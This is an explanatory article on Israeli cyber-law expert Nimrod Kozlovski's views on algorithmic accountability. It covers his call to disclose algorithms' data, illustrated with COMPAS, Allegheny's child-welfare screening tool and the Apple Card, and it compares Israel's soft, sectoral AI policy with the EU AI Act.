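# Nimrod Kozlovski on regulating artificial intelligence, and Israel's policy

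## Who Nimrod Kozlovski is and what he has said about technology and law

Nimrod Kozlovski is an Israeli lawyer, university lecturer and entrepreneur who specialises in cyber security and internet law. He is known in the debate about regulating artificial intelligence mostly for one proposal, made at a conference in Tel Aviv in November 2019. According to CTech's *Algorithms That Affect People’s Lives Should Be Transparent, Says Cyber Law Expert*, he wanted companies and public agencies to reveal the data their algorithms use to make decisions, so that people could appeal or sue when a faulty algorithm affected their lives. Most of his other reported remarks on AI also appeared as short news items in CTech, the English-language edition of the Israeli business daily *Calcalist*. His older academic work is about policing, but it deals with the closely related problem of who checks the people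 and systems that watch everyone else.

### Career and commercial interests

Kozlovski studied law at Tel Aviv University, clerked at Israel's Supreme Court and took a doctorate in law at Yale in 2005. He then did postdoctoral research at Yale's computer science department on "proactive security", which broadly means acting on the signs of an attack before it does damage. (His law firm's profile, Herzog Fox & Neeman's *Nimrod Kozlovski*, also lists a Yale PhD in computer science. The profile's own prose mentions only postdoctoral work, as does his university biography, so the PhD is probably a slip.)

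Kozlovski joined Herzog, a leading Israeli law firm, in 2013 as an adviser on internet law and online commerce. According to Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Nimrod Kozlovski*, he went on to lead the firm's technology and regulation department and founded the cyber security programme at the university's business school. Alongside his legal work, he co-founded two start-ups, PLYmedia and Altal Security, and invested in cyber security companies for the venture capital firm JVP, where he helped run a state-backed incubator. His main business now is Cytactic, which he founded and runs as chief executive. It sells what it calls an "AI-powered" platform for preparing for and managing cyber crises.

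Several of these roles give him a stake in what the rules require, most directly his role at Cytactic. Startupim's *Cytactic Cyber Management*, an entry in a database of startups, describes a product that helps business leaders "comply with regulatory requirements and insurer demands", and puts the company's funding at $16 million. A new legal duty to rehearse for a cyber attack, or to report one, would give firms a reason to buy it. Cytactic dates from 2022, so it could have influenced what he has written since then but not what he said in 2019.

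In 2019 he was a partner at Herzog, where the incentives were mixed. New rules bring work to a department that advises on regulation. But the companies that pay for the advice are presumably among those that would have to open their data to angry customers, and a lawyer trying to please them would hardly have proposed that. Venture investing also creates mixed incentives, since security start-ups gain from stricter security rules and may lose from rules that expose how their products work. These incentives don't show that he held a view for financial gain, but they are a reason to read his advice on cyber readiness with more caution than his call for disclosure.

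### Policing before the crime

In his Yale dissertation, *A Paradigm Shift in Online Policing*, Kozlovski (2005) argued that a new model of policing was replacing what he called the professional law-enforcement model online. Under the older model, which most Western countries had used over the previous century, professional public officers respond to a crime by looking for the offender, and a court punishes whoever they find. Under the new one, public bodies and private organisations act before an offence occurs, sharing the work in arrangements that are hard to untangle. The aim is security more than criminal justice, so managing risk takes priority over detecting and punishing offenders. He expected the new model to spread beyond the internet and gradually become the main way societies police themselves.

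One example is a gang that uses stolen passwords to empty bank accounts. Under the old model, the victims complain, detectives trace the money, and a prosecutor has to prove the case. Under the new one, the bank's software flags an unusual transfer and blocks it, or freezes the account. The money stays in the account, but nobody stands trial, and if the software has flagged an honest customer, no judge will hear about it.

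Kozlovski mainly objected to the traditional remedy of requiring permission in advance, as with a search warrant, where an officer tells a judge whom and what the police want to search and why, and the judge agrees or refuses. He thought such rules failed online because they slowed down useful policing and gave civil liberties little protection. Both criticisms are plausible. A warrant suits a case with a suspect and a place to search. When software scans all the traffic on a network, there is no suspect until the scan is finished, so a judge could only approve the whole operation in general terms, which wouldn't protect any particular person. And when a private company scans its own network, the American constitutional limits on searches mostly don't apply, because they bind the government.

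His alternative was to focus on making the police, and whoever polices alongside them, account for their actions afterwards. He wanted engineers to build the means of checking those actions into the technology itself. A simple example would be a log that records who searched what and on what grounds, and that the searcher cannot edit. He also wanted a culture of accountability to go with the tools. He pointed out that accountability has long been part of the daily routine of police work offline. Online policing had no such routine, so somebody would have to design one.

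He took the theme further in "Designing Accountable Online Policing", a chapter in *Cybercrime* (Balkin, Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2007), which collects work from Yale's Information Society Project. Kozlovski was one of the book's six editors and wrote its introduction with Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale.

The case for checking afterwards is strongest where searches are constant and automatic, because a reviewer with a complete record can see what the system did, while a judge who rules in advance knows only what the police expect it to do. The case is weaker where the harm is quick and hard to undo. Finding out a year later that a search was improper does not restore anyone's privacy. Someone also has to start a review, and people who never learn that a system flagged them have no reason to complain. A duty to keep records is therefore not enough unless an outside body inspects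 them without waiting for a complaint, or the people affected are told about the decision. In 2019 he proposed the second of these, though he does not connect it with his earlier work in any report of the talk.

### The talks of 2019

By 2019 Kozlovski's argument included AI, at first as a tool for the police. That April, he told a *Calcalist* conference in New York that traditional ways of dealing with crime no longer worked, Ravet (2019) reported in *Big Data, AI Mean Crime Can Now be Preempted*. He said thieves could move stolen money as cryptocurrency, their messages were encrypted and often impossible to tap, and use of the dark web (the part of the internet that needs special software to reach and hides its users) was widespread. He argued that big data and AI could give an advantage back to those fighting crime, through proactive security.

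This is the dissertation's model with better software. "The other side" has the same mix of members, since he spoke of law enforcement and cyber security companies together. The news item doesn't include the other half of the dissertation, about who would check these systems and what should happen to somebody they wrongly pick out. The item is only three short paragraphs long, so the reporter may just have left that out.

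"The law is not ready yet," Kozlovski said in London in September (Ravet, 2019, *Infrastructure Needed to Embrace Technology Is Lacking, Says Cyber Law Expert*). He said the economic environment was not ready either, and he thought societies still lacked the social arrangements to take in the new technologies. In his view, they were stuck with outdated banking systems, train designs and regulation, and they let the private sector lead innovation.

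That complaint can mean either that old rules obstruct good technology and should make room for it, or that technology has outpaced the rules that protect people and lawmakers need to write new ones. The talk's theme, the infrastructure needed to "embrace" technology, suggests the first meaning. His demand in Tel Aviv two months later was plainly for new protective rules. A person can hold both views, and many technology lawyers do, but the London remarks on their own are poor evidence that he wanted stricter regulation.

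He also did not say, in the reported remarks, what form a finished law would take. Lawmakers have to decide how binding AI rules should be and how widely they should apply. The least binding option is soft law, which consists of guidance, ethical principles and voluntary standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. A ministry can revise soft law in weeks, but someone treated unfairly by an algorithm usually cannot sue on the basis of it alone. Sectoral regulation leaves each field to its own regulator, so the banking supervisor writes the rules for lending algorithms and the health ministry writes those for diagnostic software. Horizontal regulation applies one set of AI rules across all fields, as the European Union's AI Act does. Sectoral regulators can write more exact rules because they know their field, but they risk leaving gaps between fields.

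The two choices are independent, since a sectoral regulator can issue either binding rules or guidance. Israel's AI policy of December 2023 leaned towards the lighter option in both. IAPP's *Proactive caution* describes the policy as forgoing AI legislation for the time being and relying on existing frameworks and soft law. *Israel*, by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, sums it up as sectoral.

### The record since 2020

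After the Tel Aviv talk, Kozlovski's published remarks move away from the regulation of AI. In CTech's index of items by and about him, the entries from 2020 to June 2023 concern the dark web, advice to entrepreneurs, business email fraud, and the lawyers and experts whom companies call in after a breach. In one entry, from November 2021, he called for "transparency", but he was discussing how fast-growing Israeli companies should govern themselves and plan their finances, not algorithms. A second CTech index lists him as moderator of a London panel in March 2023 on whether society was ready for the next cyber crisis.

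The Herzog profile lists the titles of two more appearances that did deal with AI, one on banks and artificial intelligence and one at a convention in Jerusalem, but does not describe his remarks at either. Publications by other Herzog lawyers on AI regulation cannot be taken as his views, since partners in a large firm often disagree.

Kozlovski has made no known statement on Israel's 2023 policy or on the EU AI Act. The CTech indexes stop about six months before Israel adopted its policy, and he lectures and speaks often in Hebrew, at conferences and to the broadcast media, so he may well have commented without leaving a written record. The lack of a known statement does not show that he approved of either text or lost interest.

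Kozlovski's fullest recent statement in his own words is an article on cyber attacks that he wrote for The Jerusalem Post (2025) at the start of that year. He wrote that criminals were automating every stage of an attack, which let them run many at once. They used AI as a weapon, and the AI tools that companies were building into their own systems gave them a new and mostly unexplored way in. He worried about attackers who might shut down lifts or tamper with fire controls in "smart" buildings, and about companies that depend so heavily on a few suppliers that one failure could bring down a whole supply chain. He advised moving "from reactive response to proactive preparation" by testing incident plans regularly, keeping threat information up to date, and making sure everybody knows their role in a crisis.

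All this is sensible, but Kozlovski signed the article as chief executive of Cytactic, which sells this kind of preparation. He argued that being unprepared always costs more than preparing, though he gave no figures for either, and he did not ask for any new law.

### Can predictive security be accountable?

Kozlovski has changed what he means by "proactive". In his dissertation and the New York talk, it means acting against other people before they have done anything, or before anyone can prove that they have. In 2025 it means that a company corrects its own practices, which threatens nobody's rights. Only the earlier meaning is in tension with a demand for accountability.

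The difficulty is partly that fraud is rare. Suppose a bank screens a million transfers, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, or 9,999 transfers. More than 99 in every 100 transfers it stops are therefore innocent. A system can be accurate by any ordinary standard and still be wrong about nearly everyone it acts against, because the thing it looks for is rare. No judge could approve ten thousand blocks in advance, which supports Kozlovski's point about warrants. But each wrongly blocked customer needs some way to correct the mistake, which supports his point about accounting for it afterwards.

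His two positions are therefore compatible, and he held both from the beginning. In his dissertation, he accepted that policing would become predictive and asked how to keep it honest. His criticism in Tel Aviv also covered crime prevention, as one of his examples of a harmful algorithm was a system that predicted whether offenders would reoffend.

Secrecy is the harder problem, because a bank that told every blocked customer exactly which signals had set off the block would also teach fraudsters what to avoid. The police face the same difficulty. An independent inspector could examine the data in confidence, which broadly fits the idea of watching the watchers, but this would not meet Kozlovski's 2019 demand that the people affected have the means to appeal or sue. In his reported remarks, Kozlovski does not explain how much a security system should have to reveal to the person it has stopped.

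## Three algorithms and the case for disclosing their data

Kozlovski made his case in Tel Aviv with three algorithms that he said had made biased decisions because of the data behind them. CTech's report of the talk does not name them, so they have to be inferred from his descriptions. The first two are probably COMPAS, a commercial risk score (a number that predicts an outcome such as reoffending) for criminal defendants, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to sort reports of child neglect. The third is the least certain, but may be the algorithm in the dispute over Apple's credit card, which broke out that same month.

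Kozlovski's first example was software used to decide who goes to prison. The US imprisons an unusually large share of its people, so the authorities considered house arrest as an alternative, and then software to rank every potential prisoner by the likelihood of reoffending. The ranking in effect decided who was sent home. Kozlovski said a check of the results showed that the databases were "outdated or otherwise inaccurate". His second example was the algorithms American social services use to assess whether a child is at risk, and he blamed their bias on decades-old assumptions. His third was credit ratings, where he said women tended to score lower than men because of outdated assumptions about their careers.

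Kozlovski's remedy for all three algorithms was to disclose their data and give people a chance to appeal or sue. "Data" here can mean either the thousands of past cases from which developers build an algorithm or the facts about one person that go into one decision. Past cases can show that a system is skewed against a group, which worried him in all three examples, but someone who wants to appeal mostly needs the facts used in their own case.

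### Scoring defendants

COMPAS comes from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at jail, and the software scores them from 1 to 10 on measures including their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica tested it in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They matched the pretrial scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

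They had two full years of records for 7,214 defendants. If a medium or high score counts as a flag, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23 per cent of the white ones. It gave low scores to 48 per cent of the white defendants who did reoffend, against 28 per cent of the black ones. Yet flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at similar rates, 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

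Northpointe replied that this last comparison was the right test of fairness and that COMPAS passed it. The company gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which included education and whether a defendant had a job, but withheld the specific calculations, which it said were proprietary.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had also made an error in assembling their data, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 per cent instead of 36.2 per cent. The 63 and 59 per cent figures are therefore too high, but the error has little effect on the rates of wrongful flags, so the main finding still holds. A critic could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, which is a small argument for disclosure.

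Northpointe's secrecy also led to a dispute over how many inputs COMPAS uses. When researchers wrote in the journal *Science Advances* in 2018 that it used 137, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this highly misleading, saying that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score. That may well be true, but the company is badly placed to complain when outsiders misdescribe its calculations, because it keeps them private.

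Kozlovski's description does not quite match this case. He described an old database and a choice between prison and house arrest, whereas ProPublica found unequal mistakes, and Broward County was deciding about jail before trial. He may have had another system in mind or simplified. The difference matters for his remedy because an agency can replace outdated records, but current, accurate ones would not necessarily remove the gap that ProPublica found.

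### Scoring families

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its screening tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener decides whether to investigate. The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 items of administrative data. The highest scores set the default to "investigate" if a child under 16 lives in the home, and low scores set it to "do not investigate" if every child is at least seven. Supervisors regularly override both defaults.

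Kozlovski's complaint is stronger when applied to what the records measure than to their age, since records from 2010 to 2014 were not decades old in 2019. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. The remaining target, removal, is still a decision by the child welfare system and the courts, so any past bias in those decisions may carry over into the score. Many of the inputs come from earlier contact with public services, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) raises the worry that this could count against families who once asked the state for help.

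The evidence on race looks contradictory, mostly because researchers have made different comparisons. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had followed the tool in the reports where screeners had a choice. It would have investigated 67.9 per cent of the black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool chose to investigate 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. Before the tool existed, the figures were 50.5 and 42.7 per cent, a gap of 7.8 points.

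The county prefers the comparison with the past. It commissioned a Stanford team to compare about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021, after adjusting for differences between the groups. In its summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the racial gap shrank by 32 per cent for investigations, 92 per cent for opening a case and 100 per cent for removals, but only the fall for opening a case was statistically significant. A separate analysis of the county's data by Rittenhouse and colleagues found significant reductions on all three measures. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child-protection algorithm, also found smaller racial gaps in investigations, at least among low-risk children. On balance, the tool probably narrowed the gap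 somewhat when used to advise people, who often ignored its advice.

There is good evidence that they did ignore it. In the tool's first year a glitch produced some wrong scores, and the screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones they were shown. Wildeman's *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they paid attention to very high or very low scores, disregarded the middle of the range and rarely changed a decision to match the score. The caseworkers complained that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data, which is close to Kozlovski's objection.

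Allegheny had already tried a version of his remedy. In April 2019, seven months before he spoke, the county's Department of Human Services published *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a methodology report with an appendix listing the tool's weighted variables. Parents still could not see their own scores. Andrew and Lauren Hackney lost custody of their baby daughter in 2021 after they took her to hospital with dehydration, and AP reported that officials would not disclose any score in the case to them. Their lawyer told the ABA Journal, for its article *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, that a caseworker had said "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. The county maintains that no caseworker sees the score once an investigation begins, but the Hackneys could hardly test either account without the score.

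Even a parent who obtained the score might struggle to correct it. The MacArthur Foundation funds the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which analysed the tool. Its summary of their analysis lists "no mechanism to amend past data" among the tool's faults.

The Hackneys' lawyer also complained to the US Justice Department that the tool discriminated against disabled parents, and said the department opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop the tool, replied that the score is only advisory and that every child welfare risk assessment she knew of, on paper or by computer, treats parents' mental health and substance use as relevant. Allegheny County still describes the tool as in use on its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

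### Credit for women

On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, set the limits. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cleared the bank of unlawful discrimination. The department's statisticians analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New York and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

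That finding covers only men and women with equivalent credit histories, so it cannot show whether women have thinner histories, or why. The regulator said that unequal access to credit remained a systemic problem. It also recalled that, before Congress outlawed the practice in the 1970s, lenders assumed that childbearing would reduce a woman's income and typically demanded a male co-signer. Kozlovski's remark about outdated assumptions fits that history better than it fits the Apple Card, and he was speaking about credit ratings in general, not one bank's limits.

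The inquiry does support his remedy. When the regulator asked, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision on every person who had complained, such as income, debts and missed payments. It had not told the customers, because American law requires lenders to explain refusals but not low limits. It had also made cardholders wait six months before appealing, a rule it dropped within days of the outcry. Promptly showing customers their own data would probably have settled many of the complaints, in most cases by revealing an ordinary reason for the limit.

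### Did American law require bias checks?

CTech also reports Kozlovski as saying that "from now on" every AI project in the US must have its database evaluated for consistent bias. No such rule existed in 2019. The closest was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that Democratic members of Congress introduced that April. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to require large companies and data brokers to assess their high-risk automated systems for bias and other problems. It would not have covered every project or applied to public agencies such as Allegheny County's, and companies could have chosen whether to publish their assessments. Congress did not pass it, and later versions have not become law either.

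The US still has no general duty of this kind. Its rules on bias apply to particular fields or places. For example, federal law bars lenders from considering an applicant's sex, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. CTech only paraphrased the remark, so Kozlovski may have been describing the bill or what he thought the law should require.

### What disclosure can show about error rates

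Suppose an agency discloses everything, and its data are recent and accurate. It scores two groups of 1,000 people each, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the score flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged people who do not | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

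The agency can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a member of group A who would never reoffend can correctly object that the score is four times as likely to flag them by mistake as a similar person in group B. This example uses round numbers to illustrate the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica. ProPublica counted about 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants as having reoffended, though its data error inflated these figures.

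The conflict arises because group A has more reoffenders. An equally reliable score therefore flags more of its members and wrongly flags more people, out of a smaller number who do not reoffend. Suppose the agency cuts wrongful flags in group A to 10 per cent of those who do not reoffend, or 50 people, and keeps its flags 60 per cent reliable. It can then flag only 125 people, of whom 75 reoffend, so it misses 85 per cent of the reoffenders in group A while still missing 40 per cent in group B. No adjustment can equalise all three of the reliability of flags, the rate of wrongful flags and the rate of missed reoffenders, unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

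Disclosing the data reveals the conflict, because anyone with the scores, the outcomes and each person's group can work out the table. A defendant looking only at their own file would see nothing odd. Legislators or judges still have to decide which row of the table should count. If a flag sends people to jail, the rate of wrongful flags seems to matter most, because the mistakes harm innocent people. If a flag only leads to an offer of voluntary help, a wrongful flag does little harm, and missing someone may be worse. The disclosed records may also mislead everyone who uses them, since ProPublica could count only arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in "reoffending" comes from policing.

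The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that any of these measures should serve as a target. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he treats them as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap, given that it helps to lock people up for crimes they have not committed. He thinks a lack of explanations and appeals is one root cause of the harm that algorithms do. His example is a Dutch system that accused people of welfare fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. On this view, the strongest part of Kozlovski's proposal is the right to appeal, which CTech's report mentions only briefly, and the case for it holds even if he is wrong about outdated databases.

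### Objections to disclosure

Privacy is the most obvious difficulty. The data behind the Allegheny tool describe tens of thousands of families suspected of neglect, and nobody should be able to browse them. But a parent can see their own entries without seeing anyone else's, and the county can publish error rates for whole groups without naming anybody. Stapleton and colleagues examined the data more closely by using anonymised records in a secure store at Carnegie Mellon University. Some hard cases would remain, such as a file that identifies the neighbour who reported the family.

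Companies also object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This argument is weaker against revealing data than against revealing a formula, and ProPublica needed only scores and outcomes to test COMPAS. A public agency can require openness when it buys a system, and Allegheny's published list of variables shows that a tool can stay in use after such disclosure. The Allegheny tool's developers told AP that they make their models public.

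Israeli law has not settled how much of the government's software the public may inspect. In 2019 Har Shemesh, a cooperative village, went to court after the tax authority refused to release a program's source code, arguing that code was not "information" under the Freedom of Information Law. The case reached the Supreme Court twice and ended without a ruling on that question, mainly because the state said it had not yet formed a policy. In the Hebrew article *Transparency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ken-Dror Feldman, Sadan and colleagues argue that the law should cover algorithms, including those that learn from data. One of their examples fits Kozlovski's argument well. If a company revealed that it had trained its CV-screening software mostly on men's CVs, the women it rejected might have grounds to contest the result.

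The technical objection is the hardest to answer, because a model's data may not reveal how the model behaves. Even Allegheny's call screeners did not know how the tool weighed its inputs, and some changed the data slightly and ran it again to see what happened. Experts can also go wrong. Stapleton and colleagues first found the tool 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners. After the county sent them corrected data and advice on preparing it, the tool came out 2 points less accurate.

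An agency can reduce the problem by explaining its data when it releases them, and by telling each person which factors counted most in their case, as Goldman Sachs did for the regulator. If the model keeps changing as it learns, the agency also has to keep the version used for the decision so that it can be examined on appeal.

Finally, officials may not act on the objections that disclosure produces. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents about three American systems, including Allegheny's, and argue that agencies record public criticism in ways that leave their plans largely unchanged. They say this began in Allegheny with procurement and design, before any community engagement. Official documents are limited evidence of why officials acted as they did. But the county published its variables, commissioned evaluations and consulted the public, and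 the Hackneys still could not find out their score. Kozlovski's proposal would have helped them only if it had given them their score and access to someone with the power to overrule it.

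## Israel's 2023 policy compared with the EU AI Act

Israel's policy of December 2023 favors sectoral regulation and soft law, so it leaves companies and agencies that use AI most of their freedom to decide what to tell the people affected. Allegheny County, for example, largely decided for itself what to tell parents about its screening tool. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead sets binding rules across sectors.

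### Israel's policy

In August 2021 the Israeli government put its innovation ministry in charge of AI policy and asked for recommendations on regulation and ethics within six months. The ministry took longer, and published a draft for public comment on 17 November 2022. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*, the ministry saw no need yet for a dedicated AI law but left room to reconsider. A client update from the law firm AYR, *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), explains that the final version kept the draft's principles and added to them. The consultation therefore did not change the basic choice. Secondary accounts date the final version between 13 and 18 December 2023, while the ministry's English summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives only the month.

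The policy covers seven "challenges": discrimination, human oversight, explainability, telling people when they are dealing with AI, safety, accountability and privacy. Its account of discrimination goes further than Kozlovski's complaint about old databases. An accurate postcode can still reveal a person's ethnic group or income, so an algorithm that uses it may discriminate even if the data are up to date. The ministry chose the word "challenges" because it wanted regulators to weigh both risks and benefits, including the chance that a well-designed system reduces existing discrimination.

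If the health ministry were worried about software that reads scans, the policy would have it first check whether existing rules on medical devices deal with the problem. If they don't, the ministry would look at what leading countries do, weigh the risk of this particular use, consult companies and the public, and perhaps run a pilot or a "sandbox", in which a company tests a product under supervision. It would prefer guidance or voluntary standards to binding rules where possible. The policy also calls for a periodic review of whether Israel needs a horizontal law.

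The policy also recommends six ethical principles adapted from those of the OECD. Under the transparency principle, people should know when AI helps make a decision about them and receive an explanation they can understand, but only "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases". The principles are not binding, and the ministry says nobody should use them to interpret the law, so a rejected loan applicant could not rely on them to support a claim under an existing statute.

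To keep the regulators consistent, the policy proposes a coordination centre that would advise them, bring them together and represent Israel abroad. IAPP notes that the centre would have no real power to decide or enforce anything, and that some regulators may lack the skills to write AI guidance or the legal authority to enforce it. When the Israel Tech Policy Institute assessed the policy soon after its adoption, the government had barely begun to staff the centre and had not allocated its funding.

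The main reasons for this light approach are economic. IAPP cites official figures that put high-tech at 18 per cent of Israel's GDP and half of its exports. Exporters have to follow foreign rules anyway, and an early Israeli law might conflict with them. This is a good argument against an unusual Israeli law, though it is weaker against a law that copies the rules exporters already follow.

The industry may need money more than freedom from regulation. Expert reports around 2020 recommended spending 5 billion to 10 billion shekels on AI. The government decisions of 2021 and 2023 provided for 550 million and up to 500 million. A research summary from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, reports the criticism that such a limited programme will keep Israel from matching its success in cyber security, which came from early and concentrated effort. Kozlovski made a similar complaint in London in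 2019 about societies that leave innovation to the private sector.

### How the EU AI Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI into four classes by risk. It bans a few, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality. High-risk systems are legal but carry strict duties. They include AI in products such as medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants, marking exams, policing and credit scoring. Chatbots and AI-generated images mostly have to be identified as AI. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

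A company that makes a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, build in automatic logging and design it so that a person can oversee and override it. Article 10 covers the database, Kozlovski's main worry, and requires the data used to train and test the system to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination. The organisation that uses the system must put a competent person in charge of overseeing it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. Public agencies and lenders must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

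For most of the listed purposes, the company that makes the system checks it against these requirements itself, then signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the documents, order changes or take a system off the market. When a bank uses the system, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor, so the EU's horizontal law also relies on specialist regulators. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this year's amendments expanded its role.

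Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned uses, and €15 million or 3 per cent for breaking the high-risk rules. The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small one. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million that broke the high-risk rules could be fined at most €300,000.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed purposes, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. As Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains, the EU wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines they need before the duties began. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital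 Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, dates those bans to 2 December 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
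| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed purposes, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

The Act can bind companies with no office in Europe. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, describes it as applying globally to those who place AI on the EU market. An Israeli start-up that sells credit-scoring software to a French bank will have to meet the high-risk rules and appoint a representative in the EU. The Act also applies if the software runs in Tel Aviv but a German lender uses its scores in Germany. It does not apply when an Israeli bank scores an Israeli customer for a loan in Israel. The start-up could therefore have to give French borrowers protections that Israeli borrowers do not get.

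### How Israel regulates AI in finance

Sectoral regulation can be binding. In August 2024 Israel's bank supervisor issued *Management of Model Risk* (Bank of Israel, 2024), a directive that requires every bank to validate its models, have independent staff challenge them and hold named people accountable. It includes specific controls for AI. The supervisor took most of it from American guidance of 2011, which fits the policy's preference for following foreign rules. The directive aims to prevent financial and reputational harm. Checks on a model's accuracy will not necessarily reveal discrimination, because a model can predict repayments well and still treat one group of customers unfairly.

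A team from the justice and finance ministries, the bank supervisor and the regulators for securities, insurance and competition worked on a wider plan. It published an interim report at the end of 2024 and its final report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2025), in Hebrew in December 2025. The team chose to offer policy guidelines instead of hard rules, and called the report only a starting point.

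The team suggests classifying AI systems as either low-to-medium or high risk. A bank or insurer would classify its own systems by the danger they pose to customers, the public and the institution itself, though a regulator could later require a different classification. The team says existing discrimination law applies in full to AI. It wants institutions to use representative training data and to check whether a system's results differ between groups with similar finances.

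The team distinguishes between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. It thinks regulators should consider requiring both kinds of explanation for high-risk systems, especially when a decision goes against the customer, such as refusing a loan. But it would not require an individual explanation every time. A bank could sometimes give a partial one, or none if it provided an adequate substitute, such as close monitoring of the system's results or a different service for the customer. The regulators' joint press release makes the same distinction.

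The team takes a similar approach to human involvement. It would require a person to take part before a decision is made only when the decision matters greatly to the customer, carries a high risk, depends heavily on the AI and has no adequate substitute safeguard. In other cases, a person might become involved only if the customer objects. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *AI Use in the Financial Sector* notes that, unlike European law, the report does not require a human alternative and allows decisions by AI alone. The European law that differs here is mainly the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but it does not require a person to make every decision.

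A bank could reduce its duties under the Israeli plan by keeping a human in the process, because the team would not require an individual explanation when AI only assists the person who decides. That makes sense if the employee exercises judgment, as Allegheny's call screeners often did, but less sense if a loan officer approves almost every recommendation in a few seconds. The EU Act is stricter because it treats a system that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk even if an employee makes the final decision. However, it exempts software that detects financial fraud, so its credit-scoring rules would not cover a bank's system for blocking suspicious transfers.

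The team also recommends loosening existing law by creating a new legal basis for training AI on personal data without relying on consent, and by letting institutions reuse some data they collected for other purposes. Barnea Jaffa Lande says this conflicts with Israel's present privacy law and may need new legislation. More data could make a system more accurate for people who are poorly represented in current records, but old customer files could also carry forward the outdated assumptions that Kozlovski criticised.

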